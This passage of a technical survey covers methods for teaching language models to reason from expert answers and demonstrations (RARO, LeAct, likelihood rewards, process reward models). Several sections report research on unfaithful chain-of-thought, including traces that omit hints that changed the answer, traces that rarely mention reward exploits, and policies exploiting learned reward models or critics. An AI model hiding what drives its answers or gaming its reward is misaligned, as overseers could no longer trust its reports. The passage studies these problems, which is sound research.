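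TraceForge also shows that an authentic style does not guarantee a genuine trace. When a language model judged whether traces were genuine, real traces scored 0.66 on average, while fake ones that TraceForge's critic had picked from four candidates scored 0.82. These scores did not measure whether the reasoning was correct.

### The cost of knowing the result

In all of these methods, the model writes its reasoning after seeing at least part of the solution. The reasoning can still be sound, because a proof is valid regardless of when its author learned the result. But when a model fills a gap in an expert's solution, its argument may differ from the one the expert had in mind, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments supplied plausible reasons for steps they couldn't remember.

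Knowing the result also removes a model's reasons for doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty and make its reasoning worse. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has no need to write "this may not work, so let me check a small case", but the student needs such checks because it will face new problems without being given the solution. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a more superficial version of this problem when students began their answers with "Based on the text" although their prompts contained no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training removed the phrase, but a missing expression of doubt in the middle of a trace is much harder to locate.

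Existing safeguards are partial. ReGFT withholds the end of the solution, which hides the answer but not the plan. InT limits the model to one step informed by the reference, then tests whether the model can finish without it. DAIL mildly pushes the student away from a model given only the results, and LeAct filters explanations written backwards from an action. InT's test is the most demanding because it checks that the added step helps a model without access to the ending, but it requires an answer key. Without one, a developer could ask the expert to strike out added steps that don't follow, which should take far less time than writing the full reasoning.

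## Inferring rewards from expert answers and actions alone

A developer can avoid the problems of expert write-ups by using only the expert's final answers or actions as demonstrations, leaving the model to work out its own reasoning. Cai and colleagues do this for questions and answers with RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization). *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does it for experts that produce actions without explanations, such as game-playing programs.

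Both methods treat the model's trace z as a hidden variable between the question q and the answer a:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid q)\;\pi(a \mid q, z)$$

The sum here is over the model's hidden thinking, whereas the earlier formula for write-ups summed over the expert's, so neither method tries to reconstruct what the expert thought.

### Why nobody can compute the sum

Maximizing the probability of the expert's answer a* would require the sum over all possible traces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{10{,}240}$ possible traces of 2,048 tokens, the limit in most of Cai and colleagues' experiments. A few sampled traces give an estimate, but on hard problems they rarely include any that lead to a*. Suppose one trace in 10,000 leads to a* half the time and the others never do. The true probability of a* is 0.00005, but an estimate from eight sampled traces will be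 zero 99.9% of the time.

The simplest workaround is to sample a trace and use log π(a* | q, z) as its reward. This needs no verifier, but it favours hedging because it maximizes the average log-probability of a* instead of the log of its average probability. If two equally common traces give a* probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the model answers like the expert 45% of the time, and the average reward is −3.51. If both traces gave a* a probability of 0.1, the model would answer like the expert only 10% of the time, but the average reward would be higher, at −2.30.

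### Rewarding the probability of the expert's answer

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested this reward on two 3-billion-parameter models. It worked well for mathematics problems with short answers. When Qwen2.5-3B always chose its most probable token, it solved 56.8% of the MATH test problems after training with this reward, compared with 55.9% after training with an ordinary outcome reward. When it sampled its tokens instead, it solved 44% with this reward and 55% with the outcome reward, as one would expect from a reward that favours hedging.

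When the answers were long, the reasoning disappeared. Training on about 50,000 theorems with proofs shrank Qwen's average trace from 226 tokens to 5, including formatting, and Llama's from 474 to 9. The models predicted the reference proofs about as well as models trained by SFT without traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer traces initially went with lower probabilities for the reference answer, which would push training towards shorter ones. Penalizing short traces kept them long but made the predictions worse. They also cite an earlier experiment that trained about ten times as long and eventually did better than SFT, so the collapse may not be inevitable.

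However, they scored proofs only by how well the model predicted the reference text, so a trace that leads to a different but equally good proof gets no credit. *RLPR* (2025) notes that the likelihood of a whole answer is overly sensitive to small variations such as synonyms, and instead rewards the average probability of the answer's tokens.

Using the plain probability of a long answer, without the logarithm, fails for a simpler reason. If a better trace raises the probability of each token in a 200-token answer from 0.50 to 0.55, the probability of the whole answer rises from about $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-52}$. Both values are effectively zero for training, although the logarithm rises by 19.

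Cai and colleagues used two rewards of this type as baselines for RARO and reported the better one for each task. One gave the same reward to every trace that left the log-probability of the expert's answer below −10. A 100-token poem exceeds that threshold only if its tokens have a typical probability above 0.9, so this reward provided almost no training signal for poetry. The poor poetry result is therefore evidence about the other reward, which used the inverse of perplexity.

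### How RARO compares answers

RARO learns a reward r(a, q) that depends only on the question and the answer. As in Shenfeld and colleagues' derivation, a penalty with weight β keeps the policy near a reference model, so the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$. To make it give the expert's answers as often as possible, one adjusts the reward's parameters φ in the direction

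$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r\big]\Big)$$

This is the usual IRL step of widening the gap between expert and policy. Both averages require only finished answers, and the model produces its own by generating one trace and one answer at a time. RARO avoids the sum because it doesn't have to find the traces that could have led to the expert's answer.

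A critic that judges one answer at a time can only guess once the policy writes like the expert. RARO's critic instead sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, without being told which is which. It writes out its own reasoning, then picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. For the mathematical tasks, the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
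|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic gets a higher expected reward from declaring a tie than from guessing whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. A policy answer identical to the expert's should therefore lead to a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. A wrong answer has a higher expected reward than that if the critic mistakes it for the expert's more than 60% of the time, so the scheme depends on a critic that can usually identify the right answer.

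Part of the standard comes from the critic's instructions, which are to determine which mathematical answer is correct, or to judge poems as a professor of creative writing would. In a Countdown example from Cai and colleagues, the critic works out both expressions, gets 24 and 87, and picks the first. Training on expert answers rewards the critic for checking carefully, but the prompt sets correctness as the criterion. That criterion is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said developers must supply.

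### Results for puzzles, mathematics and poems

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In their version of Countdown, the model must make 24 from four numbers up to 50. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 invent a prompt for each one. GPT-5 also judged the model's poems, and the last column shows how often it preferred them to the originals.

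| Training | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT on rationalized traces | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Outcome reward from a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement gained with a verifier on Countdown, but only 60% on DeepMath. A critic can check a Countdown answer with one calculation, but it may have to solve a DeepMath problem to judge the answer.

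Neither Countdown nor DeepMath shows that RARO can learn from people. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers, and the DeepMath "demonstrations" are final answers from the same answer key the verifier uses. A developer with those answers could build the verifier instead. The tasks are useful for measuring how much accuracy RARO loses without a verifier.

The poems are the only human work in the study, and they come without any reasoning. RARO's improvement on poetry is large, but the only evidence for it is GPT-5's judgments. The critic seems to be a weaker judge of poems than of mathematics. When Cai and colleagues used it to choose among 16 candidate answers in a knockout tournament, the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same kind of tournament left its poetry win rate at 25.0%. One of the critic's printed verdicts on poetry contains the garbled phrase "an abstractus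 timeframe-filled poem".

The untrained model wrote the rationalized traces by justifying each expert answer, much as in STaR, though Cai and colleagues don't mention discarding bad justifications. On Countdown, the model scored 28 points lower when trained on these traces than when trained on the bare answers. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model couldn't write good justifications. On DeepMath, the 3B model did worse with the traces (32.3% against 39.0%), but the 7B model did better.

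They also removed parts of RARO one at a time, using the 1.5B model on DeepMath, where the full method scored 41.3%:

- no reasoning by the critic: 35.9%
- no comparison of pairs: 36.9%
- no ties: 38.6%
- no old answers among the critic's training pairs: 35.4%
- separate models for critic and policy: 39.4%

Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the effects of ties and of sharing one model could be due to chance. The larger drops fit what happened during training. A critic that couldn't reason output a tie every time. When the critic was trained without old answers, it stopped detecting tricks it had previously caught, and the policy started using them again.

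### LeAct: explaining an action backwards

The experts in LeAct's poker and Liar's Dice experiments are programs that compute near-optimal probabilities for every action in a given situation. They produce no reasoning in words, so the student, Qwen3-8B, has to supply it. One round of training has four steps:

1. The student sees the situation and a rough summary of the expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations.
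2. The software removes the summary and measures how much each explanation raises the probability that the student gives to the expert's action.
3. It keeps the best two explanations, provided that they raise the probability at all.
4. The student trains by SFT to write a kept explanation followed by the expert's exact probabilities. It also practises writing the kept explanations from the summary.

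For a situation x, an expert action y and an explanation z, the score in the second step is

$$\Delta(z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The last term comes from traces the student writes without help. When the expert mixes several actions, the software averages the score over them.

Writing explanations backwards from the expert's action avoids the sum because the student no longer has to reach that action by chance, but it also lets the student use hindsight. The mathematics that Yang and colleagues start from corrects for this by weighting each explanation z in proportion to $e^{\Delta}\rho$, where ρ is the probability of writing z without knowing the action, divided by the probability of writing it with that knowledge. They leave out ρ because it is difficult to compute, and argue that it should vary little among explanations of the same action.

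An invented example shows what can go wrong if it does vary. The expert folds, and the student would fold 40% of the time without an explanation:

| Explanation | Chance of folding | Δ | ρ | $e^{\Delta}\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The opponent's bet suggests a strong hand." | 60% | +0.41 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "My hand could still improve." | 30% | −0.29 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| "Folding is best here, so I fold." | 95% | +0.86 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

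The third explanation gets the highest Δ because it states the action. It ranks last under the full weight because a student who didn't know the action would rarely have written that explanation.

Yang and colleagues give an example of a circular explanation that gets a negligible or negative score. They also found that explanations quoting the expert's exact probabilities scored lower on average than the rest. But the test detected only exact matches to three decimal places, so it would have missed a paraphrase such as "mostly fold". In one variant of the method, 93.6% of the first round's explanations merely restated the expert's strategy. That variant differs from LeAct only in which action probabilities the student trains on, so LeAct's first-round explanations probably had much the same problem.

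### Results in poker, Liar's Dice and robotics

Exploitability measures how much a perfect opponent could win from a player, so a player with zero exploitability is unbeatable. The three-player game uses a related measure. The comparison methods are SFT on the expert's actions alone and expert iteration, in which the student reasons without a hint and trains on the attempts that come closest to the expert's strategy.

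| Game | Situations | Actions only | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, small | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc poker, medium | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc poker, large | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Leduc poker, three players | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

In the two smaller poker games, the student did best without explanations, presumably because it could memorize the right actions. LeAct clearly won in the other three games. It also did better on cards it had not trained on. In Flop Hold'em, which has around a billion situations, it beat both alternatives head to head.

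The robotics result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The task was to stack cubes in a simulator, and the experts were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. LeAct lowered the average share of correctly placed cubes from 54% to 35%. Only the best of 64 attempts improved, from 82% to 89%, which helps a developer who can tell which attempt is best. On 20 tasks that none of the experts had solved, progress rose from 48% to 58%. These are probably best-of-several figures too, since LeAct averaged only 35% on the easier tasks.

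Yang and colleagues tested whether the score matters by taking one set of explanations for medium Leduc poker and keeping one per situation, chosen either by Δ or at random. The student was less exploitable when Δ chose the explanations, so the score does pick out more useful ones. A second test, in Liar's Dice, is less convincing. Exploitability was 0.439 without the scoring stage and 0.002 after two rounds with it, and Yang and colleagues attribute the whole difference to selection. But the student without the scoring stage also missed two rounds of training, and expert iteration reached 0.156 without LeAct's explanations.

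The expert's exact probabilities are at least as important as the explanations. When the student trained on its own action probabilities instead, exploitability in medium Leduc poker rose from 0.16 to 1.06. A human expert who makes one choice can't supply these probabilities. In the robotics task, where the experts also gave only single actions, Yang and colleagues had to replace Δ with a rough score for how closely the student's action matched the expert's.

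The LeAct paper presents its method as a source of reasoning data that requires no stronger language model. In practice, frontier models wrote the examples from which the student first learned to reason about each game. Because the solver has no verbal reasoning to recover, remarks about what an opponent's bet suggests can't come from it and may well come from those models.

### What the expert's output leaves open

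A reward for answers affects reasoning only through its results. For RARO, one can work out how loose this constraint is. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model covers the trace as well as the answer, as it normally does in practice, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(z, a \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z, a \mid q)\; e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$$

The last factor is the same for every trace that ends in the same answer. Training therefore makes some answers more common but keeps the reference model's mix of traces for each answer.

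Suppose a model reaches the expert's answer by sound reasoning 6% of the time and by unsound reasoning 4% of the time. If the reward multiplies the weight of that answer relative to all others by 36, these shares rise to 48% and 32%. The model now gives the expert's answer 80% of the time, but two in five of those answers still rest on unsound reasoning, and the model reaches the answer that way eight times as often as before.

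That calculation treats each question separately, but the model uses one set of parameters for all of them, so training favors a method that works widely over a trick that works occasionally. A model that simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes would get most other fractions wrong. Expert answers therefore constrain reasoning more when the questions are varied and hard to answer by luck, but they don't rule out a shortcut that works throughout the training set.

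RARO's reward does not penalize flawed reasoning if the final answer is right. In one Countdown trace, the model has to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, and finds 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. Four of the nineteen earlier attempts repeat a previous one, and four have a false label, such as 36 being "too low".

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more systematically. They used verifiers instead of expert answers, but neither kind of reward depends on the trace. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks and cut its traces short at different points to see whether the answer changed. They also checked whether another model could recover the answer from the trace without the question. During training, the trace's influence on the answer fell in 19 tasks, and the other model's ability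 to recover the answer fell in 17. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written reasoning added little. The trace's influence increased in some tasks, including Countdown, which makes Countdown a favourable test for RARO.

A few traces from a stronger model largely fixed this. On eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first trained the student on 64 traces from o3-mini, which they had told to explain the steps as if teaching. After the same reinforcement learning, another model could recover the answer from about 65% of the traces, up from less than 10%, and accuracy was higher too. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the traces, without any demonstrations. Nobody has run these tests on LeAct's students to see whether they use their explanations or have simply learned the actions.

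This looseness has an advantage, which is that the expert's writing habits can't distort the model's reasoning. The model isn't trained on write-ups, with their omitted steps, tidy order and notation, so it is free to search. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose from 33% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61% with 4,096, while the model trained by SFT on the same answers stayed at 41%. SFT was more accurate at 256 tokens, the smallest budget.

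Reasoning and answer are harder to separate in the work for which developers most want demonstrations. A legal brief is itself an argument, so a critic that compares briefs is again judging expert exposition and may reward its style. That matters less than when the critic scores the trace, because a brief should follow lawyers' conventions, and the model can still explore dead ends before writing it. A critic that sees only the two briefs also can't check the facts behind them, which is a harder problem. A model could learn to write what a well-researched brief would say without doing the research, as with the made-up findings in the generated grant abstracts.

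## Whether reasoning that trains well is the reasoning experts intended

Most of the experiments so far judged a trace by whether training on it made a model more accurate. Developers who turn to experts usually also want reasoning that an expert would accept. Measuring accuracy would be enough if the two always improved together. Some researchers have tested whether they do by training models on deliberately wrong traces, and accuracy often held up.

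### Wrong traces that still train accurate models

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) built traces that a program can check. In one example, a list of facts gives a man's employers with dates, and the question is where else he worked while at Haigazian University. The trace names the type of question (one event happening during another) and then quotes the fact that answers it. The researchers also made an incorrect version, with a wrong type and a wrong fact but the right final answer.

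They trained small models on three sets of questions. CoTemp has questions about overlapping events like the one above, MARCO has real search queries with web passages, and bAbI has very simple stories that test deduction. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
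| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Incorrect traces gave the best result in only two of the seven rows, both with small students on CoTemp. Training on them made the students' own reasoning worse. Qwen3-1.7B correctly identified the type of CoTemp question 47% of the time after training on correct traces but only 20% of the time after training on incorrect ones, even though its answers were more accurate after training on the incorrect traces.

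The "answers only" column suggests why. Except for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, no student gained more than a fraction of a point from correct traces, so these students could mostly find the answer without them. A student trained on useless traces probably learns to ignore them, while one trained on correct traces learns to rely on them and does worse when it gets the first step wrong.

The incorrect traces may also have been partly correct. Students trained on them still quoted the right fact in 57% and 74% of CoTemp questions, and on MARCO they did so more often than students trained on correct traces. If the students had learned to quote wrong facts, these scores should have been near zero, as they were on bAbI. Either some of the substituted facts were relevant or the scoring was lenient.

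Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a cleaner experiment with mazes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on half a million 30 × 30 mazes. Each training text contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the resulting path. The search followed A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, so a program could check every line of the record. For the "swapped" version of the training data, they shuffled the records among the mazes, so each path came after a search of a different maze.

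They then continued training with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on. "Valid" means the record before a correct path was an error-free A* search of the right maze.

| Mazes | Training records | Correct paths | Of which valid | Correct paths after GRPO | Of which valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
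| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes and their paths, without any searches, solved only 10%, so the irrelevant searches added 73 points. On the mazes with random walls, reinforcement learning made the correctly trained model much more accurate, but the model produced valid searches less often, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

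Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help because they follow a consistent pattern, whatever they mean. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating a model's intermediate tokens as thoughts, gives the same explanation. Swapped records may also help for more ordinary reasons. Each is still a real search, so it can teach a model which cells are next to each other, and it may be easier to write. Across all five types of test maze, 31% to 36% of the records written by models trained on correct records contained a malformed entry, compared with 4% to 10% for those trained on swapped ones.

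These are small models on artificial tasks, and the effect weakened when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text. After training on paths alone, it solved 99.7% of loop-free mazes, which left little room for traces to help. On mazes with longer corridors, it solved 78.2% with paths alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but correct traces were clearly better on the longer-corridor mazes. Llama-3.1-8B also did worst with incorrect traces in the CoTemp test, and Chandra and colleagues' traces with invented formulas hurt performance.

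Wrong traces therefore seem to do little harm when a model can get the answer without them, and more harm when it needs the steps. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model needs them.

Traces that people find easy to understand can be poor training text. Bhambri and colleagues had 100 people rate traces on a five-point scale, with 25 people for each of four kinds. Participants rated how well the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, giving the correct two-step traces 4.86 and DeepSeek-R1's long traces 3.31. Yet R1's traces were the best training text for every student model except Qwen3-8B, and the two-step traces were the worst. The raters weren't experts and saw only five examples each, but such a large gap in ratings is unlikely to be noise.

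### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the answer

Even a trace with sound steps may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. In one common test, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

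*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known results, from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged a hint it had been given 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit a flaw in its reward, its traces mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

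Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
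| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The rates depend heavily on the method. A second classifier, which searched for keywords before using three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It gave 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 68.3% from Claude. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The firmer result is that every model tested left out the hint in a substantial number of cases.

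Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful traces on ordinary questions too. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test, but not perfectly.

A model's internal activity provides more direct evidence. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's eventual answer from its activations. On easy recall questions, the probes could predict the answer long before a reader of the trace could, so much of the written reasoning came after the answer was in effect settled. The traces showed more genuine reasoning on hard graduate-level science questions. Backtracking and sudden realizations appeared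 almost only in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted sharply, so these passages seem to reflect real changes in the model and not just a learned style.

A faithful trace can still contain bad reasoning, because it may accurately show that the model relied on a false step. It is also possible for a trace to contain a valid proof that played no part in producing the answer. Recovering the answer from a trace doesn't establish that the reasoning is faithful or valid. Yu and colleagues used answer recovery as one of their measures, but they call it permissive because a trace can score well without containing every necessary step.

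When a developer replaces human demonstrations with model-written ones, filtering by final answer removes traces that end wrongly but keeps those that reach the right answer for a reason they don't mention. A student model trained on these traces learns to write plausible justifications whether or not they played any part in the answer. Human traces have a similar defect, as Maier's experiment with the hanging cords showed. Switching to model-written traces therefore replaces one set of omissions with another, and the new omissions result from the model's training rather than from an expert's judgment about what a reader needs.

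### What an expert trace demonstrates

How much these defects matter depends on whether a developer wants an expert's solution to show how to think about a problem or what counts as an adequate justification of the answer. Some researchers would rather models not learn human patterns of reasoning at all.

The case for learning how experts think is strongest where nobody can check the result. If a doctor can't know for years whether a treatment plan was right, following a reliable method is the best assurance available. Unlike a memorized answer, a method also carries over to new problems. Yu and colleagues' experiment with o3-mini offers some support. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a model on the text of a few o3-mini traces but not on the answers, so it could learn only a method. Accuracy on eight tasks later reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces, compared with about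 30% without any.

However, o3-mini could carry out every step in words, while human experts leave steps out even when they try to explain everything. Learning how experts think would therefore require recordings made while they work.

An ordinary write-up is much better evidence of what experts regard as adequate justification than of how they found the argument. A court, for example, assesses the argument in a brief regardless of how the lawyer found it. The expert chooses each line so that a competent reader will accept the conclusion, and editing out the search helps make the text informative about this standard. In the earlier example of three kinds of text, the fitted reward scored a messy but sound search far below a polished proof, which is reasonable in a reward for finished documents but a mistake in a reward for thinking.

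The same fitted reward also ranked a polished proof with a hidden gap above the sound search, which is still a mistake. A collection of good solutions shows what experts usually write but contains few examples of what they would reject. It also doesn't show how large a gap must be to matter, which depends partly on the reader. A coach may state without explanation that an angle is acute when writing for olympiad competitors, but explain why for beginners.

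*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in Nature by the company DeepSeek, argues against relying on human-written reasoning traces because they are hard to collect in quantity, bring in human biases, and limit a model to the performance of the people it copies. DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, hypothesizing that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The reward depended on the final answer and the layout, not on the content of the reasoning.

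R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown the model when to use them. Human demonstrations are unnecessary for this kind of problem.

The claim that human reasoning patterns would have held the model back is harder to establish. A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to the same model with and without earlier training on human traces. The ReGFT and InT experiments come close to this, and in both, the model did worse after reinforcement learning if it had first been trained on written solutions. But memorizing a few thousand solutions could cause this even if human patterns don't limit exploration.

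DeepSeek also used human reasoning patterns in its final model, R1. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples with a conversational, human-aligned style of thinking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes DeepSeek as saying that it got better performance than R1-Zero's by using data designed with human priors.

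DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in a trace that belong to the target language, and reports that this slightly lowered performance. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's data, not R1 itself. Results were comparable in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. Keeping to one language is a very mild constraint, so the result is weak evidence of how much performance would fall if a model had to follow human steps.

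The larger weakness in the case against human patterns is that it depends on a verifier. For general questions, DeepSeek had to use learned reward models, and it saw the policy exploit them. The reward for helpfulness rose while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. If a model found a better way to reason about a legal dispute than any lawyer has, people could recognize this only by reading an argument that meets their standards.

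In R1's training, the reward model for helpfulness assessed only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. As a compromise, a developer could likewise let the model search freely and use expert write-ups as the standard for the document it delivers. This seems the best use of ordinary expert solutions, because the experts were trying to write a finished document.

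It reduces faithfulness, though. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but brief answers may omit the hint because they omit most things. Either way, someone who read only the final answer would usually not have learned about the hint. An expert standard for write-ups would need to require them to state what the conclusion actually rests on, and checking that requires access to the thinking that produced it.

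### Having experts judge the model's steps

Experts can also mark steps that a model has written. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) did this early on for mathematics, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Lightman and colleagues built the PRM800K dataset from human labels. *MedPRMBench* (2026) credits them with first showing that a reward model that scores steps can significantly outperform one that scores whole solutions in mathematics.

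The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual labels as correct, neutral and incorrect. Many datasets record only where the first error occurs, because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, it can be unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and training raises the probability it gives to the labelled position. Suppose it gives the three steps of a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, each assuming that the earlier steps are right:

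| First error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 |

If an expert marks step 3 as the first error, training pushes 0.504 towards 1, which raises the scores of the first two steps and lowers the score of the third.

Having experts judge steps the model wrote avoids the main difficulty with expert write-ups, because training on the labels doesn't pull the model towards text that is improbable under its own policy. The model wrote both the good and the bad steps, so a notation habit that is equally common in both doesn't affect the reward.

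Labels also supply information that demonstrations lack. They cover mistakes that models make and experts don't, and they help determine how to divide credit among steps, which finished solutions don't show. They are also closer to the definition of intended reasoning, because experts state directly which steps they endorse. Experts may find it easier to notice a missing consideration than to think of it unaided, since the surgeons in the airway study recalled more when an interviewer prompted them.

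Software can score reasoning steps more cheaply than human markers can. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the software has a model continue from a step many times, and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. This score can differ from a human's judgment of the same step. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player who begins with 4 × 9 = 36 has done correct arithmetic, so a human marker could call the step correct. But no continuation from 36, 10 and 13 reaches 24, so the automatic score is zero. Automatic scoring also requires a reference answer, and the survey reports that its labels can be less reliable than human ones, though filtering by consensus improves them.

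The example also shows a limit of human labels, which, as the textbook notes, record whether a step is correct but not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. A model could get perfect marks for a long series of true but useless statements. Experts could also mark whether each step was worth trying, but they would have to judge that from the information available at that point, not from how the attempt ended.

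DeepSeek decided against process rewards for R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists DeepSeek's reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and a learned process reward can be exploited and needs repeated retraining. Better judges would help with the second problem, but the others would remain. As the policy changes, it also makes new kinds of mistakes that the old labels don't cover.

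Outside mathematics, some recent work in medicine limits how much experts have to mark:

- *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step against criteria from evidence-based medicine, such as whether the model asked a suitable question, appraised the evidence and applied it properly. It compares steps that follow similar evidence, so a step earns a high score by being better than the alternatives at that point.
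- Med-PRM, a 2025 system that *MedPRMBench* describes, has a judge assess steps with the help of retrieved documents. It reached over 80% on medical exam questions with an 8-billion-parameter model.
- *MedGUIDE* (2025) had six medical experts score 500 multiple-choice questions on five clinical criteria, then trained a reward model on their scores to rate another 15,500.

*MedGUIDE*'s experts judged questions, not reasoning steps, so their work shows only how much machine scoring a little expert scoring can support. Each question they scored supported 31 machine-scored ones. The other two systems suggest that written criteria and reference documents can replace some step-by-step marking, but they don't show how often an expert would agree with the resulting scores.

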